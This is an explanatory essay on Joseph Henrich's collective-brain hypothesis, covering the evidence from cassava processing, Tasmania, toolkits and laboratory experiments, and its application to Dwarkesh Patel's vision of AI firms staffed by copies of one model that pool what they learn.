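# Henrich's collective brain and AI copies that pool what they learn

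## How a population becomes a collective brain

According to the collective-brain hypothesis, a society owes its tools, recipes and techniques mainly to how many minds learn from one another and how easily ideas pass between them, and much less to how clever individuals are. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, has worked on the idea for more than two decades. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews scientists and AI researchers, has applied it to AI. If the hypothesis is right, it raises the question of what millions of identical AI copies could invent.

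An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots holds what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A copy, or instance, is one running session of the model, and many copies can run at once from the same weights. Each copy also has its own context, which is the text and other input it can draw on during its session. What a copy works out stays in its context unless someone passes the text on or trains it into the weights. Whether many such copies would behave like a human population depends on what makes human populations inventive.

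### Copying without understanding

Henrich summarized the hypothesis for the economist Tyler Cowen as "We innovate as groups" (Conversations with Tyler, *Joseph Henrich on Cultural Evolution, WEIRD Societies*). It rests on cumulative cultural evolution, the build-up of skills and knowledge over generations. People differ in how well they do things, and learners, including young children, pay most attention to those who seem skilled, healthy or successful, and copy them. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better. The next learners choose among these versions and copy the better ones more often, and the process repeats.

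Nobody in this process has to know why a version works. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) imagine an archer who notices that an uncle's bow shoots farther. The archer copies its thickness, its taper and the way the sinew is plaited on, although only the plaiting makes it shoot farther. Copying the useless features adds noise, but the useful one still spreads as long as it is reliably associated with success.

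Bitter cassava, a South American root crop also called manioc, is the standard example. Its roots contain compounds that release cyanide. Cooking fresh roots, the obvious remedy, usually leaves at least half the cyanide whether they are boiled, steamed, baked or fried, according to *Evaluation of the health risks related to the presence of cyanogenic glycosides*. This is probably because heat disables the plant's own enzymes before they can break the compounds down. Amazonian cooks use a longer method, described in an article in The Conversation. They grind the root, then rinse and squeeze the pulp. The water releases more of the poison, and squeezing carries it off. Drying or cooking the pulp then removes more.

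A lone experimenter would have trouble finding all of this, because taste is a misleading guide. Henrich explained to Patel in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* that rinsing improves the taste. A cook might therefore discover the early steps and then stop. But small amounts of cyanide do serious harm over the years, and *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* puts the harmful dose below what anyone can taste. A cook who dropped the last steps would save work and notice no difference when eating.

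Henrich thinks the full procedure arose as families copied their more successful neighbours. A household that happens to process its cassava more thoroughly has healthier children, and more of them. The neighbours see that the family is doing well and copy many of its habits, including the recipe. This may take a thousand years if the benefit is small. Nobody observed this in the Amazon, so the account is a reconstruction, but it gets support from Africa, where the crop evidently arrived without the knowledge of how to make it safe. Henrich told Patel that Africans took up bitter cassava without the full South American procedure and developed goitre. *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide* links a monotonous diet of bitter cassava in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to konzo, a disease that paralyses the legs, and reports cognitive impairment even in children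 without konzo in the affected regions.

How blindly people copy is still open to debate. In *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, Mercier and Morin separate the claim that traditions outdo individual ingenuity from the claim that people copy opaque practices uncritically, which they call much less intuitive. Henrich himself reports a mixed picture among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania. They understood some of the mechanics of their bows, but not the importance of compression in the wood, and they had never tried other materials. Such partial understanding is compatible with the hypothesis, which requires only that people can use effective practices without fully understanding why they work.

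The stranded explorers illustrate the same point, since they had intelligence but lacked the tradition. Sir John Franklin sailed in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage with two ships, a select crew, a large library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. All 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, according to Boyd in *Culture*. Yet the Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived around the island for centuries, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat".

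To eat seal fat in winter, a hunter had to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow, smell it to check that the seal still used it, and probe the chamber below with a curved piece of antler to plan the thrust. The hunter then waited for hours in the dark until a scrap of down over the hole moved, which meant the seal had come. The harpoon needed a detachable head on a sinew line, and because there were no trees, the meat had to be cooked over a lamp that burned seal fat. Franklin's men had about two years to learn all this. Boyd and colleagues, who list many other requirements, from five layers of footwear to reading sea ice, doubt that anyone could work it all out alone.

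This natural experiment is complicated by other possible causes. *Cannibalism*, a medical review, notes that researchers have also proposed lead poisoning and botulism as causes of the disaster, and sick people are less able to invent things. Food undoubtedly ran short, however. By comparison, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen and his crew survived two winters on the same island from 1903. Amundsen sought out the Netsilik and learned from them to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds.

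Boyd and colleagues argue that copying makes a population better off on average only if it does more than save people the effort of discovering things themselves. While imitators are rare they do well, because they get good information without that effort. So they multiply, and more and more of them copy people who were themselves copying. As these chains grow longer and the environment changes, the information passed along them becomes outdated. Imitation stops spreading when the harm from outdated information cancels the benefit of the saved effort, and by then the population is no better off on average than one that never imitated. Social learning raises the average only where it helps to produce new knowledge, for instance because learners build on earlier improvements or choose among several teachers.

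### What makes one population more inventive than another

A collective brain gains new knowledge in three main ways: lucky error, recombination of existing ideas, and deliberate experiment, usually in small steps. Boyd and colleagues describe a case from West Greenland that involves all three. In 1824 the Inuit hunter Jens Reimer wanted to shoot from his kayak, but it veered off course whenever he put down the paddle to aim. He tried trailing a line behind the boat, but this failed. He then borrowed an idea from European ships and fixed a wooden plate to the stern like a rudder, but it was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied him anyway, but their plates were worse, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. There the plates steadied the kayak well enough for shooting. Over fifty years of tinkering, hunters developed the plates into the modern kayak keel.

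Small changes matter because large ones rarely succeed. Half of all tiny random changes to a decent bow will improve it slightly, whereas a drastic redesign will nearly always spoil it. Recombination lets a population make larger changes at less risk because the parts already work elsewhere. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, see evidence of recombination in simultaneous discovery: Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who both arrived at natural selection, had read the same two authors and travelled among islands. They cite penicillin and vulcanised rubber, among others, as lucky discoveries, but add that the discoverer must be able to recognise the accident's significance. Charles Goodyear, for example, already knew what was wrong with rubber when some of it touched a hot stove. They acknowledge that they hand-picked these cases and know of no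 systematic count of how much each route contributes to innovation.

How fast these routes produce innovations depends on four inputs. The first is the number of minds. A larger population makes more attempts and is less likely to lose rare know-how because the last person who had it died.

Interconnectedness, the ease with which ideas pass between people, determines how many of those attempts reach anyone else. When Cowen asked whether India should then evolve culturally faster than Denmark, Henrich replied that Denmark has links to many other populations and a freer flow of information. *What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) argues that larger populations generally have the advantage, but that interconnectedness beyond an optimal level leads everyone to settle on the same solution too early. Its example is the electric car, which made up over a third of American car production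 in 1900. Ford's Model T then beat it on price and range, and carmakers focused on improving petrol engines for most of a century.

Fidelity is how exactly a skill passes from one mind to another. Language, teaching, writing and schools all raise it. Variation, the differences between attempts, supplies the material for selection and recombination. Variation also has a drawback, and *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) presents a simple model of it. In the model, each brain has capacity b and a society needs M fields of knowledge. If everyone specialises, each person reaches skill b in one field but shares no knowledge with people in the others. If everyone learns everything, they can all talk to each other, but each person reaches a skill of only b/M in each field. Larger populations can support more specialists, provided that enough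 people still have overlapping knowledge to connect them.

### The 2004 model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, put number, fidelity and variation into one formula. The immediate purpose was to explain why the people of Tasmania lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. In the model N learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most fall short. The typical loss in copying is α, so low fidelity means a large α. The spread of the attempts is β, and a large β means that learners draw very different lessons from watching the same performance. Average skill then changes in each generation by

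−α + β(ε + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N and ε is a mathematical constant, about 0.577.

The formula subtracts what learners lose in copying from what they gain by choosing the best teacher. Henrich assumes that skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail. On that curve, the best of N people is on average β ln N above the mean, which is the gain. The most common result of copying is α below the teacher's skill, but the long tail raises the average result a little, so the average loss is α − εβ.

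Setting the change in average skill to zero gives the number of learners at which a skill holds steady: N = e^(α/β − ε). This threshold depends on the ratio of α to β, which measures how hard the skill is to pass on. At a ratio of 7 the threshold is about 616 people, and at 9 it is about 4,550. Below the threshold the skill decays, however able the individuals are. The table gives the change in average skill per generation, in units of β.

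| Learners (N) | Skill with α/β = 7 | Skill with α/β = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.82 | −3.82 |
| 1,000 | +0.48 | −1.52 |
| 10,000 | +2.79 | +0.79 |
| 1,000,000 | +7.39 | +5.39 |

A population that shrinks from 10,000 learners to 1,000 keeps improving at the easier skill but loses the harder one. The gain rises with the logarithm of population size, so every tenfold increase adds 2.30β. When α/β is 7, growing from 1,000 learners to a million raises the gain from 0.48β to 7.39β, and adding as much again would take a billion learners.

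Improvement comes mostly from luck. At a ratio of 7, only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the teacher. In a population of 616, at least one learner does so in roughly 43 per cent of generations, and those gains are just enough to offset the losses in the other generations.

Fidelity and variation can matter more than population size. If β stays the same, cutting the typical loss, α, by one β does as much as multiplying the population by 2.7. More surprisingly, copying errors help, because more varied attempts include better ones and the next generation copies only the best. Doubling β while α stays the same lowers the threshold from 616 people to about 19. If copying is perfect, α and β are both zero, so the next generation keeps the best performer's skill but adds nothing to it, whatever the value of N.

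Some of the simplifications are harmless. Henrich found the same pattern when he replaced the Gumbel curve with another distribution. He also let only a fraction of learners copy the best performer while the rest copied their parents, which slows the change in proportion but leaves the threshold the same. The assumption that α is constant is more doubtful, because skills usually become harder to learn as they grow more complex. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues cite a later model in which, as learning gets harder, the benefit of a larger population levels off. They also point out that the formula applies only to skills too difficult for people to work out alone.

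One of the more important assumptions is that everybody can identify the best performer and get close enough to learn from them, which Henrich acknowledges makes cumulative improvement easier. N is therefore the number of people in effective contact, which can differ widely from a headcount. Henrich reduced an estimated 4,000 Tasmanians to about 800 learners by leaving out children and older people and allowing for the division of labour between the sexes. Regular contact with other groups would raise the figure.

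The other assumption is that the attempts are independent. The head start of β ln N comes from taking the best of N separate draws, and in this model learners' attempts vary only because they make different mistakes. Suppose a million learners fell into groups of a hundred, and everyone in a group made the same mistakes. They would count as only 10,000 independent learners, and at a ratio of 7 the gain per generation would drop from 7.39β to 2.79β.

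## What tests of population size and connection have found

Researchers can't experiment on history, so they compare populations that geography kept apart. The largest such comparison is between continents. Henrich told Patel that almost every important invention first appeared in Eurasia, which had the most land and people, and where ideas could travel easily from east to west. The economist Michael Kremer had made the comparison more systematically in 1993. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, and hardly any technology passed between them for about ten thousand years. Kremer found that the regions that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. The population of Flinders Island died out. The hypothesis predicts this ranking, but there are only five regions,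 and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

Population size alone is a poor explanation for why the Industrial Revolution began in Europe. Patel pointed out that in 1500 England had about three million people and China at least a hundred million. Henrich replied that China's size had given it an advantage for centuries, when gunpowder, paper and printing reached Europe from there. He attributed the later reversal to greater connection among Europeans. In his account, the Catholic Church's ban on cousin marriage broke up large kin groups, after which Europeans moved around more, learned trades from strangers and crowded into towns. Henrich's team tested part of this using the places of birth and death of a few million famous people, and found that more of them moved in and out of a district after a bishop arrived there.

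Without independent measures of connection, researchers could use connection to explain away every case in which a prediction based on population size fails. This problem recurs throughout the long dispute about tools in small societies.

### Tasmania

The sea cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich's 2004 paper lists skills that Tasmanians probably lost afterwards, including how to make bone tools, warm clothing, nets, fishing spears, spear-throwers and boomerangs. Henrich sees a similar decline among the Dorset people of the Arctic, who began to lose technology after they had spread out, their languages had diverged and they had lost contact with one another.

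The Tasmanian evidence is weaker than the list suggests. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) write in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have made and then given up, probably about 4,000 years ago. Bone points are also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which are all harder to make. If isolation had caused them to lose the most difficult skills first, these should have disappeared before bone points.

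Henrich, Boyd and seven other co-authors replied later that year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They left Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on it. They added that tools are used in sets. A bow is useless without a string, so people who forget how to make bowstrings may stop making arrows too. A simple tool could disappear this way, but applying the idea to Tasmania would require knowing what the bone points were for.

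### Toolkits and the argument over whom to count

Pacific islands allow a cleaner comparison because water separates populations that live in similar ways. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific societies. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Toolkits grew with population, but more slowly. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but five to six times as many kinds of tool.

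*Population Size and Cultural Evolution* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found a similar pattern in 40 farming and herding societies. Larger societies had more tools, and their tools were more complex, even after accounting for the risk that food supplies would fail. Among hunter-gatherers, however, Mark Collard's group mostly found that this risk predicted toolkits better than population size, which was not a predictor. A plausible reason is that people who would go hungry if they missed an animal put more work into specialised gear.

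Vaesen and colleagues, including Collard, counted eight studies that had tested population size against at least one other possible cause. Kline and Boyd's study found an effect of population size, as did one by Collard's group on 45 food-producing societies. The other six found no such effect, and in four of them environmental risk was the only factor that mattered.

Henrich and colleagues replied that the theory concerns everyone who shares know-how, whereas the hunter-gatherer studies counted only the members of local groups. One study treated nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, although the Shoshone intermarried, formed alliances for raiding and held rituals together every year. Several of the Californian peoples in the sample used the same shell money. Henrich and colleagues compared the studies' approach to counting the kinds of tools in American cities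 and finding that big cities have no more kinds than small ones.

The headcounts were also doubtful. When the co-authors checked 15 Californian groups against another compilation, only one figure matched. For the North Foothills Yokuts, one source gave 360 people and the other 3,900. Random errors of this size can hide a real effect. Several of the six negative studies also drew on the same figures, so they hardly count as six separate tests.

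This criticism is a sound reason to set aside the negative results, but it does not make them evidence that population size matters. Collard's group found an effect of population when they studied larger and more clearly separate societies, which favours the reply. But larger societies also have more specialists, and Vaesen and colleagues object that neither positive study controlled for specialisation. Full-time blacksmiths make complex tools because they practise more, whereas in Henrich's 2004 model large populations do better because they have better teachers to copy. Henrich and colleagues respond that specialisation is itself a product of accumulated knowledge and population size, so it is not a rival cause. If they are right, population size matters, but the toolkit studies still cannot show that it matters for the reason given in the model.

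Henrich also told Patel that human brains have shrunk over the past 10,000 years, perhaps because specialists can get by knowing less. The shrinkage is disputed. In 2022, Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the skull measurements behind a similar claim and found no decline.

### Whom people learn from

The reply is strongest on how people learn. In the 2004 model, learners copy the best performer, but fieldworkers mostly report that children in small societies learn from their parents. When Vaesen and colleagues simulated people learning only from their parents, population size made no difference to skill. Earlier simulations in which everyone copied the majority gave the same result. The anthropologist Dwight Read made a similar objection to the Tasmanian explanation in 2006, and Henrich answered it that year.

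Henrich and colleagues point out that the original paper had already included some learning from parents, and that this did not change the threshold. The objection therefore holds only if no learners copy the best performer.

People almost certainly do not learn only from their parents. Aka foragers in central Africa told researchers that they had learned most skills from their parents, but boys and young men learned to hunt elephants from great hunters. Another study compared the food taboos of parents and their grown children among farmers and foragers in the Congo Basin. The children had first learned the taboos at home but revised them after the age of about 20 under the influence of people outside the family. People who name a parent as their teacher may be remembering only who taught them first.

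The anthropologist Adrian Bell estimated the terms of the 2004 formula by measuring how well women in Tonga were learning an old weaving technique. Their skills followed the lopsided curve that Henrich had assumed, and Bell's estimates of the copying loss and the spread implied that the technique could plausibly decay if the instructors were not good enough. The Tongans had already lost it once, after European contact, and were reconstructing it from a tattered museum piece.

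The dispute about the deeper past left both sides with weaker evidence. In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas used genetic data to link population density to the spread of complex tools and ornaments in the Upper Palaeolithic, which began in Europe about 45,000 years ago. Vaesen and colleagues cite newer genetic estimates that put Europe's population at a low point at that time. Henrich and colleagues reply that such methods do not distinguish changes in a population's size from changes in how divided it is. This objection also weakens the 2009 estimates, although Powell's team tried to limit the problem by relying on regions where populations had mixed.

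Evidence from outside archaeology is more favourable. The reply cites a study of Polynesian languages in which larger populations gained words faster and smaller ones lost them faster. Language is a useful test because speakers of different languages have trouble borrowing from each other, so the number of speakers is closer to the number of people who share what they know. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe a study of American counties between 1880 and 1940, in which counties with larger populations tended to have more patents per person. This pattern was stronger where surnames were more varied. People with the same surname also patented more if they lived in a more diverse county, which makes it less likely that the diverse counties merely had more inventive families.

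### Group size in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can decide who is in contact with whom. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues at the University of Montpellier put 366 male students in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. According to *Bigger groups make better tools* in Science News Explores, the players watched a demonstration, then played 15 rounds of a computer game in which they drew arrowheads or fishing nets. The net earned more but was harder to draw. Players could see how well the others in their group had done and copy any of them.

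Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* (2013) reports that larger groups developed more effective designs. The table shows that they were also less likely to give up the net. Its last column gives the result expected if every player had a one in five chance of drawing the net in the last round, whatever the others did.

| Players per group | Groups | Groups with no net in the last round | Expected from headcount alone |
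|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 (53%) | 64% |
| 4 | 12 | 5 (42%) | 41% |
| 8 | 12 | 2 (17%) | 17% |
| 16 | 12 | 1 (8%) | 3% |

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, objected that Andersson and Read calculated each individual's chances as if group members did not influence one another, while claiming that group size changed how individuals performed. The one in five chance is Derex's own estimate for a player alone. With that figure, the results are close to what headcount alone would produce. Large groups kept the net because they had more players, any one of whom could preserve it. Individuals in larger groups were slightly more likely to draw it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Derex thinks group size should matter mainly through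 headcount anyway. The experiment therefore supports the claim that large populations lose fewer rare skills, but is much weaker evidence that a large group makes its members more capable.

In a 2014 study, Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues varied how many teachers each learner had. Participants recreated a picture with image-editing software, then passed on what they had learned to the next participants, for ten "generations". Performance improved over the generations when participants could learn from five predecessors, but not when they had only one. A second experiment began with people trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster when learners had a single teacher. In the last generation of each experiment, everyone with five teachers did better than everyone with one.

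Kempe and Mesoudi's *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* also found an advantage for larger groups, using jigsaw puzzles and 80 participants. One earlier experiment found no effect of group size. Henrich and colleagues suspect that its task was too easy. That would fit the 2004 formula, since a few learners are enough to maintain an easy skill, but it is also a convenient explanation to give after the fact.

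### Why partly connected groups can do better

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested whether groups do best when everyone learns from everyone, as these experiments might suggest. They had 144 students, in 24 groups of six, develop a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. Players began with six ingredients, which allow 56 different mixtures. Two of these mixtures each unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. A1 led to A2 and then A3, while B1 led to B2 and then B3. To get further, a player had to combine A3 with B3.

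In half the groups, all six players saw one another's mixtures and scores after each of the 72 trials. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 trials each player saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three trials at a time before returning to their own.

| Groups that discovered | Fully connected (of 12) | Partly connected (of 12) |
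|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 | 11 |
| B3 | 4 | 8 |
| both A3 and B3 | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that found both ingredients went on to combine them. The fully connected groups were ahead early on because each discovery reached six people at once, and in almost 70 per cent of cases players took up a useful new ingredient within two trials. But this rapid spread also held them back. Once somebody had made progress on one path, the early mixtures on the other path scored worse than what everyone already had, so nobody had a reason to explore it. On average, these groups found their best remedy after only 35 trials and made no progress in the second half of the game.

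The pairs copied success just as readily, but for 36 trials they had only each other to copy, so some took path A and others path B. Later visits brought the two paths together. Isolation helped only if the pairs happened to choose different paths. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had taken the same path. Contact could also come too soon. In two groups the pairs started on different paths, but during the first visits they saw that one path was ahead, and everyone switched to it.

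Derex and Boyd designed their game to require recombination, so their result shows what can happen with such problems but not how common they are. An earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts gave the opposite result. Better-connected groups did better at searching a map for the most valuable spot. But players could jump anywhere on the map at any time, so a lucky jump could rescue a group that had settled on a poor spot. In Derex and Boyd's remedy game, switching to the neglected path meant starting again with weak ingredients. Technology usually resembles the remedy game in this respect, because most inventions depend on earlier ones.

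The game also left out the main danger of isolation, which is losing skills. A player could reproduce another's mixture perfectly by looking at it, so small groups never lost anything they had learned. Real skills are harder to pass on, and a pair of people cut off for long would forget some of them. Derex and Boyd therefore expect the best arrangement outside the laboratory to lie somewhere between full contact and isolation. Where it lies depends on how fast groups invent things and how fast news of inventions reaches them, because separate groups stay different only if they invent faster than the news arrives.

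### The internet puzzle

If the collective-brain hypothesis is right, the internet should have produced a surge of invention, because it connected more people than any earlier technology. Patel asked Henrich why growth and productivity figures show no clear sign of one. Henrich agreed that there should have been more innovation, but he had no full answer and was not satisfied that anyone had found the best way to measure the effect.

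Henrich's partial answer was that people share ideas with those they trust, and that trust usually requires meeting in person. Even in this century, a direct flight between two cities increases the flow of ideas between them, although both are already online. Some research suggests that the effect is larger between more culturally distant cities, where people probably have the most to learn from each other. The flight evidence calls for some caution because airlines tend to open routes between cities that already do business. But Henrich also sees the effects of distrust in older data. Around 1900, immigrants from southern Italy, where people tended to distrust strangers, at first added little to American patenting, but their children were already much more like other Americans in this respect.

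The remedy game suggests another explanation, which Henrich did not offer in the interview. The internet may connect people so well that they all settle on the same ideas too early. In that case more contact should make things worse, whereas it should help if the problem is a lack of trust. The evidence from flights somewhat favours the trust explanation, but it shows only that ideas travel further, as they would also have done in a fully connected group in the remedy game.

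## Patel's case for AI copies and Henrich's doubts

If slow teaching and distrust of strangers hold human societies back, a company staffed entirely by copies of one AI might avoid both problems. Patel imagined such a company in *What fully automated firms will look like*, a January 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay he developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He assumes a future AI that can do almost anything a person can, and considers how a firm would work if AIs did every job, including the chief executive's. He was only 25 per cent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will operate.

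### A company of copies

Patel's main example is an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The human Pichai oversees about 200,000 employees and knows most of their work only through filtered reports. Google could run as many copies of the AI as it had chips for. The copies could replace all 30,000 middle managers, then plan every product, review every code change and answer every customer. Patel expects less friction among them than among human managers, who may put their own interests ahead of the company's.

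A central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would send out these copies and take back what they learned. Many would be specialised models made by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires the other's skills. One might cover every component in a data centre. Mega-Sundar could absorb their experience by reading summaries, or engineers could write specific insights directly into its weights. The copies could also exchange latent representations, the patterns of numbers that a model computes internally before it produces words. New copies would then start with everything the earlier ones had learned.

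Human organisations can't do this because nobody can copy a brain, so each new worker needs years of teaching. An AI firm would pay for the training once and spread the cost over thousands of copies, and so could afford to give each one expertise in every relevant field. It could also copy a whole team that had worked well together. Another top engineer would need only computing time, and the firm could spend heavily on its most valuable decisions. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar alone.

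Patel takes his explanation of why this would speed up innovation from Henrich. He quotes a passage from Henrich's book *The WEIRDest People in the World*, which says that societies differ in inventiveness largely because information flows more freely in some than in others. Patel adds that historical data point to population size as the key input, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. The toolkit studies had mixed results, and Henrich thinks connection mattered more in Europe's rise. Patel's case doesn't depend on which matters more, though, because he expects AI firms to have both enormous populations and near-perfect connection.

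AI firms could also evolve in a way that human firms can't. The writer Gwern Branwen argues that the best companies can't copy themselves until they fill the economy because nobody can duplicate the people in them. Patel expects AI firms to copy themselves, including their culture, and markets to select the better versions. He doesn't expect internal planning to replace the market, because a firm that judged itself only by its own measures could lose track of what customers want.

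Patel writes that copies will have almost no miscommunication, but he concedes in a footnote that communicating without words may have a drawback. Putting a thought into a limited number of words or symbols forces the sender to compress it into an actual insight. He therefore suspects that AI firms will want to keep some limit of this kind, though not necessarily human language.

### Henrich's doubts

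In March 2025 Patel argued to Henrich that AIs can copy all they know without teaching, pass on a whole state of mind instead of describing it, and multiply without limit. If a collective brain depends on size and connection, Patel asked, wouldn't a society of AIs produce a world people could hardly recognise? Henrich said he had no strong opinions. He saw great potential for expanding the collective brain, but he also had several worries.

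One of Henrich's doubts was that AIs might lose the benefit of chance meetings. He cited a study that used phone-location data from Silicon Valley and found that companies cite each other's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. Patel replied that AIs could in effect meet everybody at once. He suggested that a future model might hold the whole internet in its context, and that people would then seem as isolated by comparison as the Tasmanians seem to us. This answers the worry only in part, because in Derex and Boyd's remedy game, the groups whose members all saw everything were the ones that never combined the two paths.

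Henrich also worried about losing the copying errors that lead to innovations. Patel suggested that AI already makes such mistakes, since language models hallucinate, or present false statements as true. He said that at some level this is no different from creativity. Henrich allowed that somebody might find a way to harness hallucination. They would need to tell the rare useful error from the rest, which human populations do by copying whoever does best.

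Shocks such as wars, pandemics, economic crises and bad weather keep bringing new information into human societies, and Henrich also feared that a uniform AI system would get too little of it. Some of the most important innovations have been institutions that nobody designed for their eventual effects. Henrich's example was the Church's marriage rules, which he wasn't sure an AI would have thought of.

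Patel argued from this example that if modern Europe owes so much to a fluke, the advantage should go to whoever can try the most random changes and keep the ones that work. Nobody knows how to copy the culture of a company like SpaceX, and even the company may lose it as people leave. If its staff were AIs, somebody could make a thousand exact copies of the organisation and give each a different hardware problem. Somebody could also copy teams with other cultures, including how their boards make decisions.

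Henrich found this interesting "as a kind of broad sketch", but worried about copying too exactly. An organisation that suits present conditions might not work ten years later, when everything around it has changed. He suggested keeping many different versions as a remedy. This brings him close to agreeing with Patel, although neither explained how to make sure the versions differ enough.

They disagreed more about who would choose the problems. Henrich was interested in using AI to help groups of people, who have the advantage of caring about things and wanting to invent them. Patel expected AIs to end up doing everything. Henrich still thought people would work out which problems needed solving, and that AIs might not be very good at it, but he added, "I don't know. We'll see."

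Patel doubted that a single superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, is the right thing to imagine, and Henrich agreed. Patel said Henrich's work had made him less inclined to expect the big effects to come from one mind ten times as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann.

Patel nevertheless thought individual ability must set some limit. Ants have farming, livestock and division of labour, he said, but no amount of selection will get them to the moon. Henrich answered that most human societies never got there either, and that the ones that did relied on culturally evolved tools such as standards of evidence. He accepted, though, that chimpanzees could not develop science through culture without genetic evolution too, which implies that a collective brain still needs fairly capable members.

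Mega-Sundar's copies work as a population, but whenever it reabsorbs what they have learned and sends out new copies, the new ones all start from the same knowledge. The more completely the firm merges its copies, the more it resembles the single mind that Patel and Henrich doubted.

### What exact copying gains and what it may cost

Henrich's 2004 formula helps in weighing their arguments, though neither of them mentioned it. In the formula, average skill falls with copying loss (α) and rises with the spread of learners' attempts (β) and the number of learners (N). Patel's claims amount to reducing α to zero and making N enormous. Without copying loss, average skill would rise however few copies there were, as long as their attempts differed at all. Henrich's concern that AI copies might lack errors, accidents and shocks means, in the formula, that β might shrink too.

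The table compares AI copies that have no copying loss with people learning a skill for which α is seven times β. It gives the change in average skill per generation, in units of the human β. The figures illustrate the formula and don't measure any real AI.

| Learners | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People | +0.48 | +7.39 |
| AI copies, same spread as people | +7.48 | +14.39 |
| AI copies, half the spread | +3.74 | +7.20 |
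| AI copies, a tenth of the spread | +0.75 | +1.44 |
| AI copies, no spread | 0 | 0 |

A thousand copies would stay ahead of a thousand people until the copies' spread fell to about a fifteenth of the human spread, but a million copies would fall behind a million people once their spread fell to about half the human spread. Losing variation does more harm in large populations because the formula multiplies β by the logarithm of N. Henrich's worry therefore matters most for the very large populations that Patel has in mind.

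But α can fall without β falling too. When people learn imperfectly, the same errors cause both the losses and the variety. AI developers can separate the two by copying a model exactly and then giving the copies different tasks, information or instructions. Patel's plan to test many cultures would do this on a large scale, and Henrich's suggestion of many versions has the same purpose.

The harder problem is that the copies may share the same blind spots. Shalizi and Farrell (2026), in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, see AI agents as replaying stored human culture. If they are right, copies of one model draw on the same stored culture even if their instructions differ, and a million attempts might amount to far fewer independent attempts.

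### Learning on the job

Exact copying also reproduces only what is already in a model's weights. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that AI models lacked continual learning, the lasting improvement that people get from experience at work. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. A model might start giving good suggestions partway through a session, after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned about his preferences when the session ended.

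Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone without letting any student practise. One student makes a mistake, and the teacher sends them away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and has to play Charlie Parker at the first attempt. However good the notes become, nobody learns the saxophone this way. Patel had seen a milder version in the coding tool Claude Code, which condenses long sessions into summaries. It sometimes undid an improvement that had taken much work, because the summary left out the reason for it.

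In the 2004 formula, α is close to zero when someone copies a model's weights but can be large when one copy passes its experience to another in writing. The January essay had assumed this problem would not arise. Patel now gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Once that happened, he expected a sudden jump, because models could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies". One AI would in effect be learning every job in the world, and might quickly become a superintelligence even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

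Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed that continual learning was a major bottleneck, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Two researchers who commented on Patel's essay were less convinced that solving it would take so long. Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that it would be solved by the end of 2028, expecting AIs that write code better than people to speed up the research. Ryan Greenblatt thought existing training methods could work much as human learning does. In Greenblatt's view, AIs are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt also warned that the jump to superintelligence might be slower than Patel suggested if learning as efficiently as people do takes a lot of computing power.

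In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described an idea suggested by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents, which are AIs that carry out tasks on their own, would do different jobs and bring what they had learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would combine it through distillation. The idea is close to mega-Sundar, but Patel was now more cautious about how soon it would arrive and how large the gains would be. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, and that competitors would soon copy any early success.

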